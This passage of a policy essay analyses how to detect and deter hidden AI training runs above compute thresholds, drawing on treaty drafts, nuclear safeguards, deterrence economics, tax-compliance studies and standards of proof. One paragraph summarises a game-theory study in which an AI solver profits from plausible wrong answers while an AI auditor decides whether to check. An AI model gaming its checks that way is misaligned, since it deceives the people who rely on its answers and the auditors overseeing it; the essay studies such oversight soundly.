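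|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Sanctions, extra monitoring or surrender of chips | A finding that a member violated the treaty | Executive Council, by consensus |
| Sabotage, seizure or military attack | "Credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in violation of the treaty | Any member state, subject to review by the council |

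A government that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation within five days. If the explanation does not settle the matter, it can ask the council for an inspection, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours of the decision. The council initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres or a finding against itself. The draft does not define "credible" or set a standard of proof for a finding.

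The treaty requires the least agreement for its most drastic measures. A single member can attack a data centre on its own evidence, although the attack must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Because of the assumption in Article II, credible evidence of a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP could on paper justify an attack. Scher and colleagues accept that risk because they believe a single violation could cause human extinction. A missing notification under the AI Act does not justify comparable haste. The treaty also requires governments to penalise individuals for forbidden research in proportion to its severity, but it does not specify what proof is needed.

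Outside evidence mainly helps find violations. Governments would collect several years of sales records from chip makers and distributors and compare them with the register. Foreign inspectors could check samples. Scher and colleagues consider such records very useful for finding clusters of 1,000 chips or more. But they estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and the official records would not show where those chips ended up.

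Intelligence agencies would look for unregistered sites using satellite images, intercepted communications and informants. Whistleblowers, who may include suppliers' employees, would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum, and confidentiality agreements could not be used to silence them. The treaty does not require corroboration, so one engineer's report could lead to an inspection if the council found it credible, even without a supporting sales record or satellite image.

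### The nuclear precedent

Scher and colleagues take many of their provisions from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries do not divert material to weapons. Its inspectors use a calculation much like compute accounting:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. According to the glossary, the agency aims to detect the diversion of that much within one month if the material is almost ready for use in a weapon, three months if it is in spent fuel, and a year if it would need further enrichment. Inspectors usually set their statistical tests so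 that the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent.

Under the IAEA's standard agreement from the early 1970s, each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material and inspectors verify them. If the agency cannot verify that no material was diverted, its board can report the country to the United Nations Security Council without proving a diversion. This is a close precedent for holding missing evidence against the party under inspection.

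The IAEA also considers information from other governments. In 1992, its inspectors found that samples of North Korean plutonium did not match the country's declaration. The United States supplied satellite images of suspected waste sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors' measurements and the American images both suggested that the declaration was inaccurate, but the agency was unable to verify it because North Korea refused the inspection.

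For AI, a compute threshold could serve as the significant quantity, but the draft treaty sets no target for the probability of detecting a hidden run or of raising a false alarm. Past computing is also harder to check than a store of plutonium, which inspectors can weigh again, because they cannot remeasure last month's chip-hours. If nobody recorded what the chips did, even an honest developer may be unable to reconstruct it.

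### Innocent gaps, costs and trade secrets

Nuclear accounting also shows how large an innocent gap can be. In January 2003, Japan announced that 206 kilograms of plutonium were missing from the accounts of its reprocessing plant at Tokai. This was about 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had separated since 1977, and more than 25 significant quantities. Officials attributed much of the gap to material lost in waste, radioactive decay and earlier overestimates. For a developer with 100,000 chips, a 3 per cent error in accounting for 90 days of chip use would be 6.5 million chip-hours, enough for a hidden run of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

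*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. Inspectors would first ask for clarification and then investigate the particular gap. If doubts remained, they could demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or a partial penalty. Honest developers would be protected from an immediate full penalty but could still receive a partial one. The report also limits its scope to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months, which makes small discrepancies less important.

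Proving that something did not happen can be expensive. A developer would have to document every service it runs for customers, every failed experiment and every idle chip, and it could never fully prove that it had no chips elsewhere. Replacing four million insecure chips with secure ones at $30,000 each would add $120 billion. The researchers answer that inspectors can check random samples and add monitoring devices to existing chips. A law that covers only training also needs fewer checks than one that covers every use of a model. They have no comparable answer for hidden chips, so it makes sense to limit the developer's burden of proof to chips it is known to control and have the regulator search for others.

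Inspectors who see a developer's code, data and parameters could leak them to a competitor or a foreign government. A trusted cluster could reduce this risk by releasing only a result such as "pass" or "fail", and the signed statements that Petrie and colleagues propose would conceal even the exact amount of compute. Monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends simple, open designs that both sides have examined. These safeguards depend largely on technology that was unfinished in 2025, and without it inspectors would need more direct access to the developer's secrets.

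Presuming a violation is therefore fair only if an honest developer can afford to disprove it. A regulator could instead require developers to keep sealed logs and fine them when logs are missing, without treating the gap as proof of a hidden run. This resembles the suggestion that refusing to cooperate should itself be a violation. But a guilty developer would then destroy the logs if the fine for missing logs was lower than the fine for the hidden run. The EU avoids a similar problem with its information requests by setting the same maximum fine for an incomplete answer as for failing to notify.

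## What a corroboration rule does to deterrence

A corroboration rule requires two convincing sources for a penalty, so a developer that hides a training run can avoid the penalty even if one source reaches the regulator. This makes a penalty less likely, so a fine of any given size deters less. The rule also protects honest developers from false accusations, which matters for deterrence as well as fairness. Economists have a simple way to calculate both effects, but nearly all the field evidence comes from taxes and pollution.

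### The smallest fine that deters

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and money in other ways. Suppose a developer gains an amount G by hiding a run, the fine is F, and the chance that the regulator will impose it is p. If the developer keeps the gain even after paying the fine, for example because it has already beaten a competitor to market, its expected profit from hiding the run is G − pF. Hiding the run does not pay if

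F > G/p.

If the developer loses the gain when the regulator catches it, for example because it has to withdraw the model, its expected profit is (1 − p)G − pF. The condition becomes

F > G(1 − p)/p.

This fine is smaller by G. With a 50 per cent chance of a penalty, the fine has to exceed twice the gain if a penalised developer keeps the gain, but only the gain itself if the developer forfeits it.

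The chance p covers both discovering a violation and proving it. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats p as depending on what the state spends on "finding violators and proving that they are liable". A rule that makes proof harder can therefore reduce deterrence as much as dismissing some inspectors would.

Polinsky and Shavell's best-known formula sets the fine at the harm divided by p, not the gain divided by p. Under it, a factory that saves more by polluting than the harm it does to others will pollute and pay any fine. A legislature that wants developers to disclose every run above the threshold doesn't accept that outcome, so it has to base the fine on the gain. Polinsky and Shavell note that a society that gives no weight to violators' gains will want more deterrence, possibly complete deterrence.

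Both conditions assume that the developer cares only about the average outcome. For such a company, halving p and doubling the fine leaves deterrence unchanged if it keeps the gain even when caught. If it loses the gain when caught, the fine has to more than double, because the company now gets away with the gain more often. A larger, rarer fine would deter a company more if it dislikes risk and less if it likes risk. Becker cites early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction mattered more than the size of the punishment, which he interpreted as a sign that offenders liked risk. Robbery statistics are weak evidence about AI companies, but a start-up that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds has a similar attitude to risk, because it cannot lose more than it owns. For that start-up, a higher fine may not make up for a lower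 chance of paying it.

### An invented example

Nobody has measured how often evidence of hidden training runs comes to light, so the numbers in this example are invented. A developer would gain $100 million by hiding a run. The regulator has a 50% chance of obtaining usable evidence from inside the company, such as a log from an employee, and an independent 40% chance of obtaining usable evidence from a third party.

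If either source is enough for a penalty, the developer escapes only when both are missing:

p = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7.

The fine must then exceed $100 million / 0.7, or about $143 million. If the law requires both, p is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the fine must exceed $500 million. The corroboration rule makes the necessary fine three and a half times as large, although the violation and the available evidence are the same.

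Suppose a new law makes cloud providers report their largest customers, which raises the chance of third-party evidence from 0.4 to 0.9. Requiring both sources then gives p = 0.45 and a fine of about $222 million. Compulsory reporting restores much of the deterrence lost to the corroboration rule, but not all of it. Without the rule, the same reports would raise p to 0.95, and a fine of $105 million would be enough. Reporting raises p with or without the rule, but p is always lower when corroboration is required.

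A maximum fine of $1 million, like California's, would not deter this developer even if the regulator caught it every time. A maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, like the EU's, is $150 million for a developer with turnover of $5 billion. That is just enough if the law accepts either source alone, but too little if the law requires both, with or without compulsory reporting. For a developer with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, which is enough in all these cases.

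Large companies are not necessarily easier to deter, because their gains may be larger too. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover deters a gain of up to 2.1 per cent of turnover when p is 0.7, up to 1.35 per cent when it is 0.45, and up to 0.6 per cent when it is 0.2. If the company with $20 billion in turnover stood to gain $400 million from secrecy instead of $100 million, it would be as hard to deter as the smaller one. These figures assume that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which it may well not do for a first violation.

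The effect of the rule also depends on the assumption that the two sources of evidence are independent. If third-party evidence appeared only in cases where inside evidence had also appeared, p would be 0.5 when either source is enough and 0.4 when both are required, so the rule would make little difference. But for a developer that trains on its own chips in its own data centre, the chance of useful third-party evidence may be close to zero. If inside evidence is enough, p is still 0.5 and a fine of more than $200 million will deter the developer. If corroboration is required and the chance of third-party evidence is zero, no fine will deter it, because p is also zero.

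### How many of the accused are guilty

The corroboration rule also reduces false accusations, which these figures don't show. Suppose that each source wrongly points to an honest developer 5 per cent of the time, again independently, and that 2 per cent of developers have hidden a run. Of 10,000 checks, 200 would then be of guilty developers and 9,800 of honest ones.

If either source is enough, the regulator accuses 140 of the guilty and about 956 of the honest, because the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^2, or 9.75 per cent. Only 13 per cent of the accused are guilty. If the law requires both sources, the regulator accuses only 40 of the guilty and about 25 of the honest, because the chance of two false alarms is 0.25 per cent. The guilty then make up 62 per cent of the accused, or 79 per cent if reporting is compulsory and false alarms do not increase.

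| Rule | Chance of a penalty for a hidden run | Fine needed if the developer keeps the gain | Fine needed if it loses the gain | Chance that an accused developer is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source is enough | 70% | $143 million | $43 million | 13% |
| Both sources required | 20% | $500 million | $400 million | 62% |
| Either source is enough, with compulsory reporting | 95% | $105 million | $5 million | 17% |
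| Both sources required, with compulsory reporting | 45% | $222 million | $122 million | 79% |

With 30 developers of large models rather than 10,000, the regulator would wrongly accuse about three a year if either source were enough, and about one every 14 years if the law required both. Three wrongful accusations a year would soon discredit the law, unless an investigation cleared most of the accused before any fine.

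False accusations also make it less attractive to obey. In Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, wrongly fining the innocent weakens deterrence just as wrongly acquitting the guilty does. A developer compares the risk of a fine if it hides a run with the risk if it does not. If q is the chance that the regulator fines an honest developer, hiding a run does not pay if

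F > G/(p − q).

If every accusation leads to a fine, the necessary fine rises from $143 million to $166 million when either source is enough, but only from $500 million to $506 million when the law requires both. With compulsory reporting and both sources required, it rises from $222 million to $223 million. The correction is small in most cases, but it matters for the developer with a turnover of $5 billion. Its maximum fine of $150 million, which seemed just sufficient when either source was enough, is now too low. Accepting either source still deters far more than requiring both, though the difference is smaller than in the first calculation.

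### When both sources make the same mistake

A corroboration rule keeps false accusations rare only if the sources make errors for different reasons. Estimates from different organisations can still share an error. A cloud provider might calculate a run's compute from its own count of chip-hours, and an employee from the company's log, but if both assume a utilisation of 40 per cent when the true figure was 28 per cent, both estimates will be too high.

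Suppose that two of the five percentage points in each source's false-alarm rate come from mistakes that affect both sources. Each source is as accurate as before, but both now give a false alarm for about 2.1 per cent of honest developers, instead of 0.25 per cent. The chance that an accused developer is guilty falls from 62 per cent to 16 per cent, almost the same as the 15 per cent if the regulator accepted either source. If every false alarm came from a shared mistake, requiring both sources would be worse than accepting either, because the second source would clear no innocent developers and would often be missing when a developer was guilty. Eight per cent of the accused would be guilty if both sources were required, compared with 22 per cent if either were enough.

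Counting sources is a poor test of corroboration, because sources that share an assumption can repeat the same error. An invoice for 10,000 chips and an employee's email about a run can both be wrong, but probably not for the same reason. The regulator should ask how each figure was derived and, where it can, replace shared assumptions with measurements. A measured utilisation from one source might protect an honest developer better than a second estimate.

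### Kaplow on the cost to lawful activity

In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow, whose work with Shavell on self-reporting appeared earlier, asks how a rule of proof changes what people do before anyone accuses them. Lawyers usually ask instead how likely it is that the accused broke the law.

In Kaplow's account, requiring less evidence has two effects. It raises the expected penalty for harmful acts, so fewer people commit them. It also raises the expected penalty for harmless acts that look similar, so some people give those up, which he calls chilling. The right amount of proof is the point at which the harm prevented by a further reduction would equal the value of the lawful activity lost. That point depends on how harmful the violations are, how valuable the lawful activity is, and how many people would change their behaviour in each case.

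A company may look as if it is hiding training when it lawfully stops a run just below the threshold, uses thousands of chips to answer customers' questions, or spends months on experiments that fail. In the invented example, an honest developer with a turnover of $5 billion would expect to lose about $15 million per check if either source were enough and the regulator always imposed the maximum fine of $150 million. Under a corroboration rule, it would expect to lose less than $400,000. A lawful project worth $10 million would go ahead only under the corroboration rule. An honest developer might also keep more records than it needs, or stay far below the threshold to avoid any argument about it. Polinsky and Shavell describe such excessive caution as common where liability depends on fault, as it does under the AI Act.

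Kaplow's approach also explains why no fixed probability of guilt can determine when to punish. Suppose the law cuts the share of developers with a hidden run from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Under a corroboration rule, the chance that an accused developer is guilty then falls from 62 per cent to 29 per cent. The evidence is as good as before, but fewer developers are guilty. A regulator that required a probability above 50 per cent would have to stop punishing developers just as the law began to work.

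A government can demand strong proof without weakening deterrence if it also spends more on investigations or raises fines, and fewer honest people then suffer. Combining a corroboration rule with compulsory reporting is one way to do this, but cloud providers have to keep and submit the records, and someone has to check them. The maximum fine may also be too low to make up for the remaining loss in p. For hidden runs, the main question is how the harm from a model whose developer evades safety duties compares with the value of the lawful computing that false accusations would discourage, and nobody has good figures for either.

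### What happens when third parties report

Tax authorities have used third-party records for decades. Henrik Kleven and colleagues tested how much these records matter in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Employers, banks and other third parties report about 95 per cent of income directly to the authority, and the auditors found that well under 1 per cent of this income was missing from tax returns. Roughly 40 per cent was missing of the income for which the authority had only the taxpayer's word.

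The following year, the authority sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit, either with certainty or with a 50 per cent chance. Recipients reported more of the income that only they knew about, and the certain threat had the larger effect. The letters made no noticeable difference to income that third parties had already reported. This fits the deterrence formula, which predicts that a higher chance of a penalty will change behaviour where that chance was low but do little where it was already close to one.

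American estimates show a similar pattern without an experiment. *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (Internal Revenue Service, 2022) compared how much income Americans misreported in tax years 2014 to 2016. The IRS has since used these estimates to project losses for later years.

| Type of income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Third parties report it and deduct the tax, as with wages | 1% |
| Third parties report most of it but do not deduct the tax, as with pensions | 6% |
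| Third parties report some of it | 15% |
| Third parties report little or none of it | 55% |

People with something to hide may choose work that leaves few records, so the differences are not purely an effect of reporting. Still, the gap between 1 and 6 per cent suggests that prevention, in this case an employer deducting the tax before the worker receives the money, helps even where information is good. The closest equivalent for training runs is the stricter scheme that Heim and colleagues describe, in which a cloud provider withholds its chips until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

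*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) shows a limit to checking reports against information from third parties. Ecuador's tax authority compared companies' returns with such information and wrote to those that seemed to have reported too little revenue. The companies that corrected their returns reported more revenue, and they matched the authority's estimate when the letter mentioned it. But for every extra dollar of revenue they also reported 96 cents of extra costs, which the authority could not check as easily, so it collected very little additional tax.

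A developer could do the same. If the AI Office confronted it with cloud bills for 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer could accept the total but claim that 2.2 × 10^25 went to failed experiments, which would bring the run below the threshold. A law that relies on third-party records must also make such claims checkable, through usage logs or the developer's own documents.

The people who supply the records also need a reason to be honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid them directly. Auditors doing ordinary audits reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did.

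For half the plants, the researchers changed the auditors' incentives. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants, especially the dirtiest ones, reduced their pollution. The researchers tested these changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

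A cloud provider that depends on one developer for much of its revenue has a conflict of interest like that of the auditors whom the Gujarati plants had chosen. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random would also suit checks on a provider's figures. But random assignment works better with hundreds of plants than with a handful of developers and perhaps three firms qualified to audit them. Repeating the measurement is harder still, because an inspector can return to a chimney but cannot observe a training run after it has finished.

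Applying the tax results to AI developers requires even more caution. A Danish employer reports thousands of ordinary salaries through a routine system and rarely gains from understating them. The largest AI developers negotiate individual contracts, own many of their chips and can afford excellent lawyers. Researchers can also detect small differences in behaviour in a sample of 40,000 people, while a regulator with 20 or 30 developers might never learn whether a new rule had deterred anyone.

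None of these researchers tested a corroboration rule. Denmark's tax authority can correct a return even when no employer or bank has reported the income, and the auditors in the experiment did so. The studies are good evidence that third-party reports make violations easier to find, and so less common, but they contain no evidence that forbidding penalties in cases without such reports helps. If anything, the Danish letters suggest that forbidding them would weaken deterrence, because people became more honest about income that no one else had reported when they expected someone to check it.

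### Why higher fines can lead to fewer inspections

A higher fine is the simplest answer to a low p, but it may lower p further. Polinsky and Shavell mention that juries may be less willing to convict when the punishment is severe, and that violators may try harder to avoid detection. If a government raised the fine to $500 million to make up for a corroboration rule, a developer could spend more on building its own data centre, where fewer outsiders would see the run.

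The regulator may also change its behaviour. In the game theory model called an inspection game, the regulator inspects only if it expects an inspection to be worth its cost, and the developer breaks the rules only if it expects to get away with it. If every developer obeyed, the regulator would stop inspecting, and developers would then stop obeying. The only stable outcome is for each side to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

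Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a similar game between two AI models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A solver answers problems and can gain from a plausible wrong answer, while an auditor decides whether to check its work. At equilibrium, the chance of an audit equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward and its penalty, so a larger penalty means fewer audits. How often the solver behaves well depends only on the auditor's payoffs, so a larger penalty does not improve its behaviour.

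The same reasoning applies to a regulator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspection costs the regulator $1 million and catching a violation is worth $20 million to it. The fine is $600 million, and the gain from hiding a run is still $100 million. If either source of evidence is enough, inspecting a guilty developer leads to a penalty 70 per cent of the time. In equilibrium, developers hide about 7 per cent of their runs and the regulator inspects about 24 per cent of the time. Doubling the fine to $1.2 billion reduces the inspection rate to 12 per cent, but developers still hide 7 per cent of their runs.

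A corroboration rule changes the result much more than the fine does. If an inspection of a guilty developer succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, it isn't worth its $1 million cost to the regulator until developers hide 25 per cent of their runs. The regulator then has to inspect 83 per cent of the time to stop them hiding more. The rule therefore increases both violations and inspections, because most inspections of guilty developers fail. With compulsory reporting and a success rate of 45 per cent, developers hide about 11 per cent of their runs.

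These results depend on a regulator that decides afresh each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), an authority instead announces in advance how often it will audit each kind of claim, and must keep to that. Their example is an American benefits agency that checks whether applicants own too much to qualify. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve its audits without changing anyone's behaviour, and save the money. When the authority is bound by its announcement, higher penalties can only help. Das and colleagues model a large population in which no single applicant affects the total, so their exact results do not carry over to a few developers, but the advantage of a binding promise does. A law could require the regulator to examine every large developer's compute records once a year, even if it had found nothing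 for five years.

The inspectors' pay can weaken such a promise. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to supervise AI companies. If the government pays regulators only for catching unsafe companies, companies respond to careful regulators by behaving safely, the payments stop, and regulators no longer find it worth investing in good tests. Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators all the time, except when they miss something they should have found. These results come from a mathematical model with 50 companies and 50 regulators, not from observation. A public agency faces a similar problem if politicians judge it by the number of fines it issues, because successful deterrence would make it look idle.

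### Losing the model, the lead or the customers

Besides a fine, a developer could face an order to withdraw the model, which could take away the gain from hiding the run. In the invented example, this reduces the fine needed for deterrence by $100 million, from $500 million to $400 million under a corroboration rule, and from $143 million to $43 million if either source is enough. The fine falls by a larger proportion where a penalty was already likely, because a developer that is unlikely to be penalized will probably keep the gain anyway.

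*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) applies the same formula to a real audit method. A customer pays another company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether it did the work as agreed. The audit relies on sealed logs and random re-runs like those described earlier. If the auditor checks a random sample of ten out of 200 training steps, the chance of finding at least one bad step is 5 per cent when there is one, 23 per cent when there are five and 41 per cent when there are ten.

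Xia and colleagues calculate that, if a cheating company loses its gain when caught, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain for one bad step, 3.4 times for five and 1.45 times for ten. If the company kept its gain, each of these ratios would rise by one. Auditors can also concentrate on steps that look unusual. In tests on one training job, this reduced the time for an equally reliable audit by 49 and 67 per cent for two kinds of cheating, but increased it by 38 per cent for a third kind that left few unusual traces. The paper measures how well the audits work, not whether they deter anyone. It also assumes that the auditor knows about the job, so an undeclared run would have no chance of being detected until someone found it.

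Withdrawal may come too late to take away the whole gain. If the developer has already earned half of it when the order arrives, the fine under the corroboration rule has to exceed $450 million instead of $400 million. But withdrawal can also cost the developer more than the gain from secrecy, because it loses the revenue it would have earned by obeying the law. If that revenue were worth more than $400 million, the threat of withdrawal would deter without any fine, provided the developer believed the threat. The developer might doubt it, because withdrawing a popular model would hurt millions of users and, as discussed earlier, the Commission's power under Article 93 to order withdrawal does not clearly cover a missing notification.

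There are smaller precedents for making a company delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. Deleting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would be a much heavier penalty, and a court would probably want correspondingly strong evidence.

Delay works in a similar way. Suppose the developer hid the run to release its model two months early, and each month of sales is worth $50 million. To deter this, a suspension would have to last almost three months if either source of evidence were enough, ten months if the law required both, and four and a half with compulsory reporting. Unlike a fine based on turnover, a suspension also affects a start-up with no sales yet. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the regulator slows down the companies it catches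 instead of fining them, and a company slowed to half speed still beats one careful competitor a third of the time. Even a severe delay therefore leaves some of the gain.

A mistaken suspension is harder to correct than a mistaken fine. A court can order the Commission to repay €150 million with interest, but it can't restore the customers a company lost to competitors while it was suspended. A government that uses suspensions to make up for weak fines therefore increases both the harm done by each false accusation and the chilling effect that worries Kaplow.

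Damage to a company's reputation can cost it far more than legal penalties do. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for false financial reports, and estimated that the companies' lost reputation was worth more than seven times all their legal penalties. But in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly found that companies lost about as much market value as they paid in penalties and costs, with little sign of any further loss from damaged reputation.

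The difference probably arises because false accounts harm investors, who then trust the company less, while pollution mostly harms people who do no business with it. A hidden training run is closer to pollution. Customers may not mind that a developer avoided its safety duties if the model works well. They would mind more if it had also lied to them about safety tests, and investors would mind if they discovered that it had concealed a large expense. A corroboration rule wouldn't prevent these losses, since customers and investors can leave because of a single leaked log, even a forged one.

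## How much proof is fair

A law can protect honest developers from mistaken fines by requiring a high standard of proof, corroboration or both. Courts in Europe and the United States often apply high standards of proof but seldom require corroboration. When they do, the corroborating evidence does not always have to come from outside the company.

### The case for strict proof

A compute figure is usually an estimate. The developer in the earlier example, which rented 4,000 chips for 90 days, was below the EU threshold at 30 per cent utilisation and above it at 40. A large developer could face a fine of hundreds of millions of euros over that difference. The Commission would also investigate, bring the accusation and decide the outcome. The Court of Justice can cancel the fine later, but customers and investors will already have read about it.

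Officials may also misread records that somebody else made for another purpose. Suppose a cloud provider's log lists 6,500 chips for 90 days. An official calculates that the run must have exceeded 10^25 FLOP even at 20 per cent utilisation. But the log counts the hours the customer reserved the chips. If the customer used them for only 45 days, at 30 per cent utilisation, the true total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

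*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a real error of this kind. American prosecutors used a program called FST to interpret DNA samples. Experts who examined its source code found an undocumented step that left out some weakly informative data. Later work showed that this step overstated the likelihood of guilt. The experts could see the code only because a court had ordered its disclosure.

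These are good reasons for a high standard of proof but weaker ones for a corroboration rule, because a second cloud record could also count reserved hours. Access to the Commission's file protects the developer better, because the developer's experts can correct the calculation. Uncertainty about utilisation also matters much less when the developer's managers wrote down the total.

### Three standards

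The lowest of the three main standards is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. Any probability above 50 per cent satisfies it. "Clear and convincing" evidence must make a fact highly probable. Proof "beyond reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, must leave no reasonable explanation consistent with innocence. Courts have not fixed percentages for the two higher standards.

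The bill for 4,000 chips shows how much the choice of standard matters. For illustration, this example assumes that all the chips trained one model and that every utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent is equally likely. The run crosses the EU threshold at about 32 per cent utilisation, so the probability of a violation is about 70 per cent, which meets only the lowest standard. If "clear and convincing" meant 75 per cent, the bill would have to show about 4,300 chips, and if "beyond reasonable doubt" meant 95 per cent, about 5,800.

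| Proceeding | Usual standard |
|---|---|
| Fine imposed by the European Commission | Evidence that supports a "firm conviction", with any doubt resolved in the company's favour |
| Penalty imposed by an American federal agency after a formal hearing | More likely than not, unless a statute provides otherwise |
| Civil penalty in an American federal court or under California's SB 53 | More likely than not, unless a statute provides otherwise |
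| American prosecution for a false statement to a federal agency | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The European standard of proof comes from competition law. In *JFE Engineering v Commission* (2004, available on BAILII), the EU's Court of First Instance held that the Commission needs precise and consistent evidence to support a "firm conviction" that a violation took place. If the judges still have doubts, the company must win. The court based this on the presumption of innocence, which it applied to competition cases because of the nature of the violations and the severity of the fines.

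No court has yet decided whether the same standard applies to fines under the AI Act. A developer would have a strong argument that it does, since the Commission imposes both kinds of fine and both can be a percentage of worldwide turnover. If it does, the Commission would find it harder to fine a developer than a Californian prosecutor would, even though the maximum under the Californian statute is much smaller.

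A lie to an American federal agency can also be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and important to the agency's work, and that the defendant made it knowingly and wilfully. An honest error in estimating utilisation would not qualify. The EU has no comparable offence of its own for false answers under the AI Act, and the Commission can punish them only with fines.

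### When one company accuses another

*JFE Engineering* also contains the closest thing in EU law to a corroboration rule. The Commission had fined eight makers of steel tubes for agreeing to stay out of one another's home markets. Its main witness was Mr Verluca, chairman of Vallourec Oil & Gas, which was part of one of the accused companies. He said that European and Japanese producers had made the agreement at regular meetings. The Japanese producers denied agreeing to share markets.

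The court found Verluca highly credible. He had attended the meetings, had weeks to prepare his second statement, and was incriminating the company he represented. But the judges held that one company's admission cannot prove the guilt of other companies that dispute it without supporting evidence. They took this rule from the Court of First Instance's *Enso-Gutzeit OY v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), which annulled a cartel decision against one company for lack of proof.

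The judges asked for less support than usual because Verluca was so reliable. They found some in internal notes that Vallourec's staff wrote in 1990, several of them by Verluca himself. The Japanese producers objected that these notes recorded only one company's views. The judges agreed that this reduced the notes' value but accepted them as corroboration, along with papers a British producer drafted in 1993. The court upheld the main finding. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, each Japanese producer's fine fell from €13.5 million to €10.9 million, partly because the Commission had treated European and Japanese companies unequally.

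The rule would rarely apply to a training run, because usually only one company is under suspicion. It might apply if the Commission investigated a cloud provider for helping to hide a run and the provider blamed the developer. The provider's older usage logs could then support its accusation, even though both came from the provider.

With an engineer's scheduler log, nobody is shifting blame to a rival, because the developer made the log and the Commission would use it against the developer. EU courts have accepted that a single document can prove a violation if it is clear and reliable. The Commission may use a document without revealing who supplied it, according to headnotes of a cartel judgment on vLex. An engineer's memories alone would be weaker evidence. The judges in *JFE Engineering* gave an employee's answers less weight than answers given on behalf of the company, and would probably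 want documents as well.

### When a third party's report is not enough

In American tax law, a third party's report may need supporting evidence. In *Portillo v. Commissioner* (1991), a contractor told the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that it had paid a painter about $35,000, but the painter had declared only about $11,000 from that contractor. The IRS believed the contractor and sent the painter a tax demand. A federal appeals court called this arbitrary because the IRS had merely compared two documents and chosen one.

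Congress added a similar protection to the tax code in 1996. By then the IRS was using computers to match third parties' income reports with tax returns and routinely demanding the difference. Mondaq's *Taxpayer Bill of Rights 2 Allows Challenge to Statutory Notice* describes the new provision as a curb on potential abuse. Under Section 6201(d), reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code*, the IRS must produce "reasonable and probative information" in addition to the third party's report if the taxpayer reasonably disputes that report in court and has fully cooperated. Full cooperation includes giving the IRS access to witnesses and documents.

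The statute requires the IRS to check a disputed claim, but the additional information can come from the same third party instead of a second independent witness. An IRS legal memorandum advises that officials may have to contact the payer if the taxpayer denies receiving the money. A contractor's bank statements could therefore support the contractor's own report.

Applied to a training run, this rule would let the regulator start with a cloud provider's total. If the developer disputed the total and opened its logs, the regulator would have to examine the provider's utilisation data or find other support for the figure. A developer that refused access would lose this protection. According to the blog Procedurally Taxing, the IRS can get information from the company that filed the report more easily than the taxpayer can. The Commission lacks this advantage because it apparently cannot compel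 a cloud provider to answer.

Under another section of the tax code, section 7491 (reproduced in Justia's *Burden of proof*), a taxpayer who presents credible evidence can shift the burden of proof on a disputed fact to the IRS, but only if the taxpayer has kept the required records and cooperated. Large companies cannot use the provision. According to *A Reply to Professor Schoenfeld* (2001), tax procedure generally places the burden of producing information on whoever has it. A disclosure law could likewise require the developer to produce its logs while leaving the regulator to prove the violation.

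### Unexplained wealth and unexplained chips

Courts also accept proof by subtraction. In *Holland v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for tax evasion although the government had no record of the hidden income. Investigators had calculated how much richer a couple had become and compared it with what they had declared:

unexplained income = growth in wealth + spending − declared income − untaxed receipts

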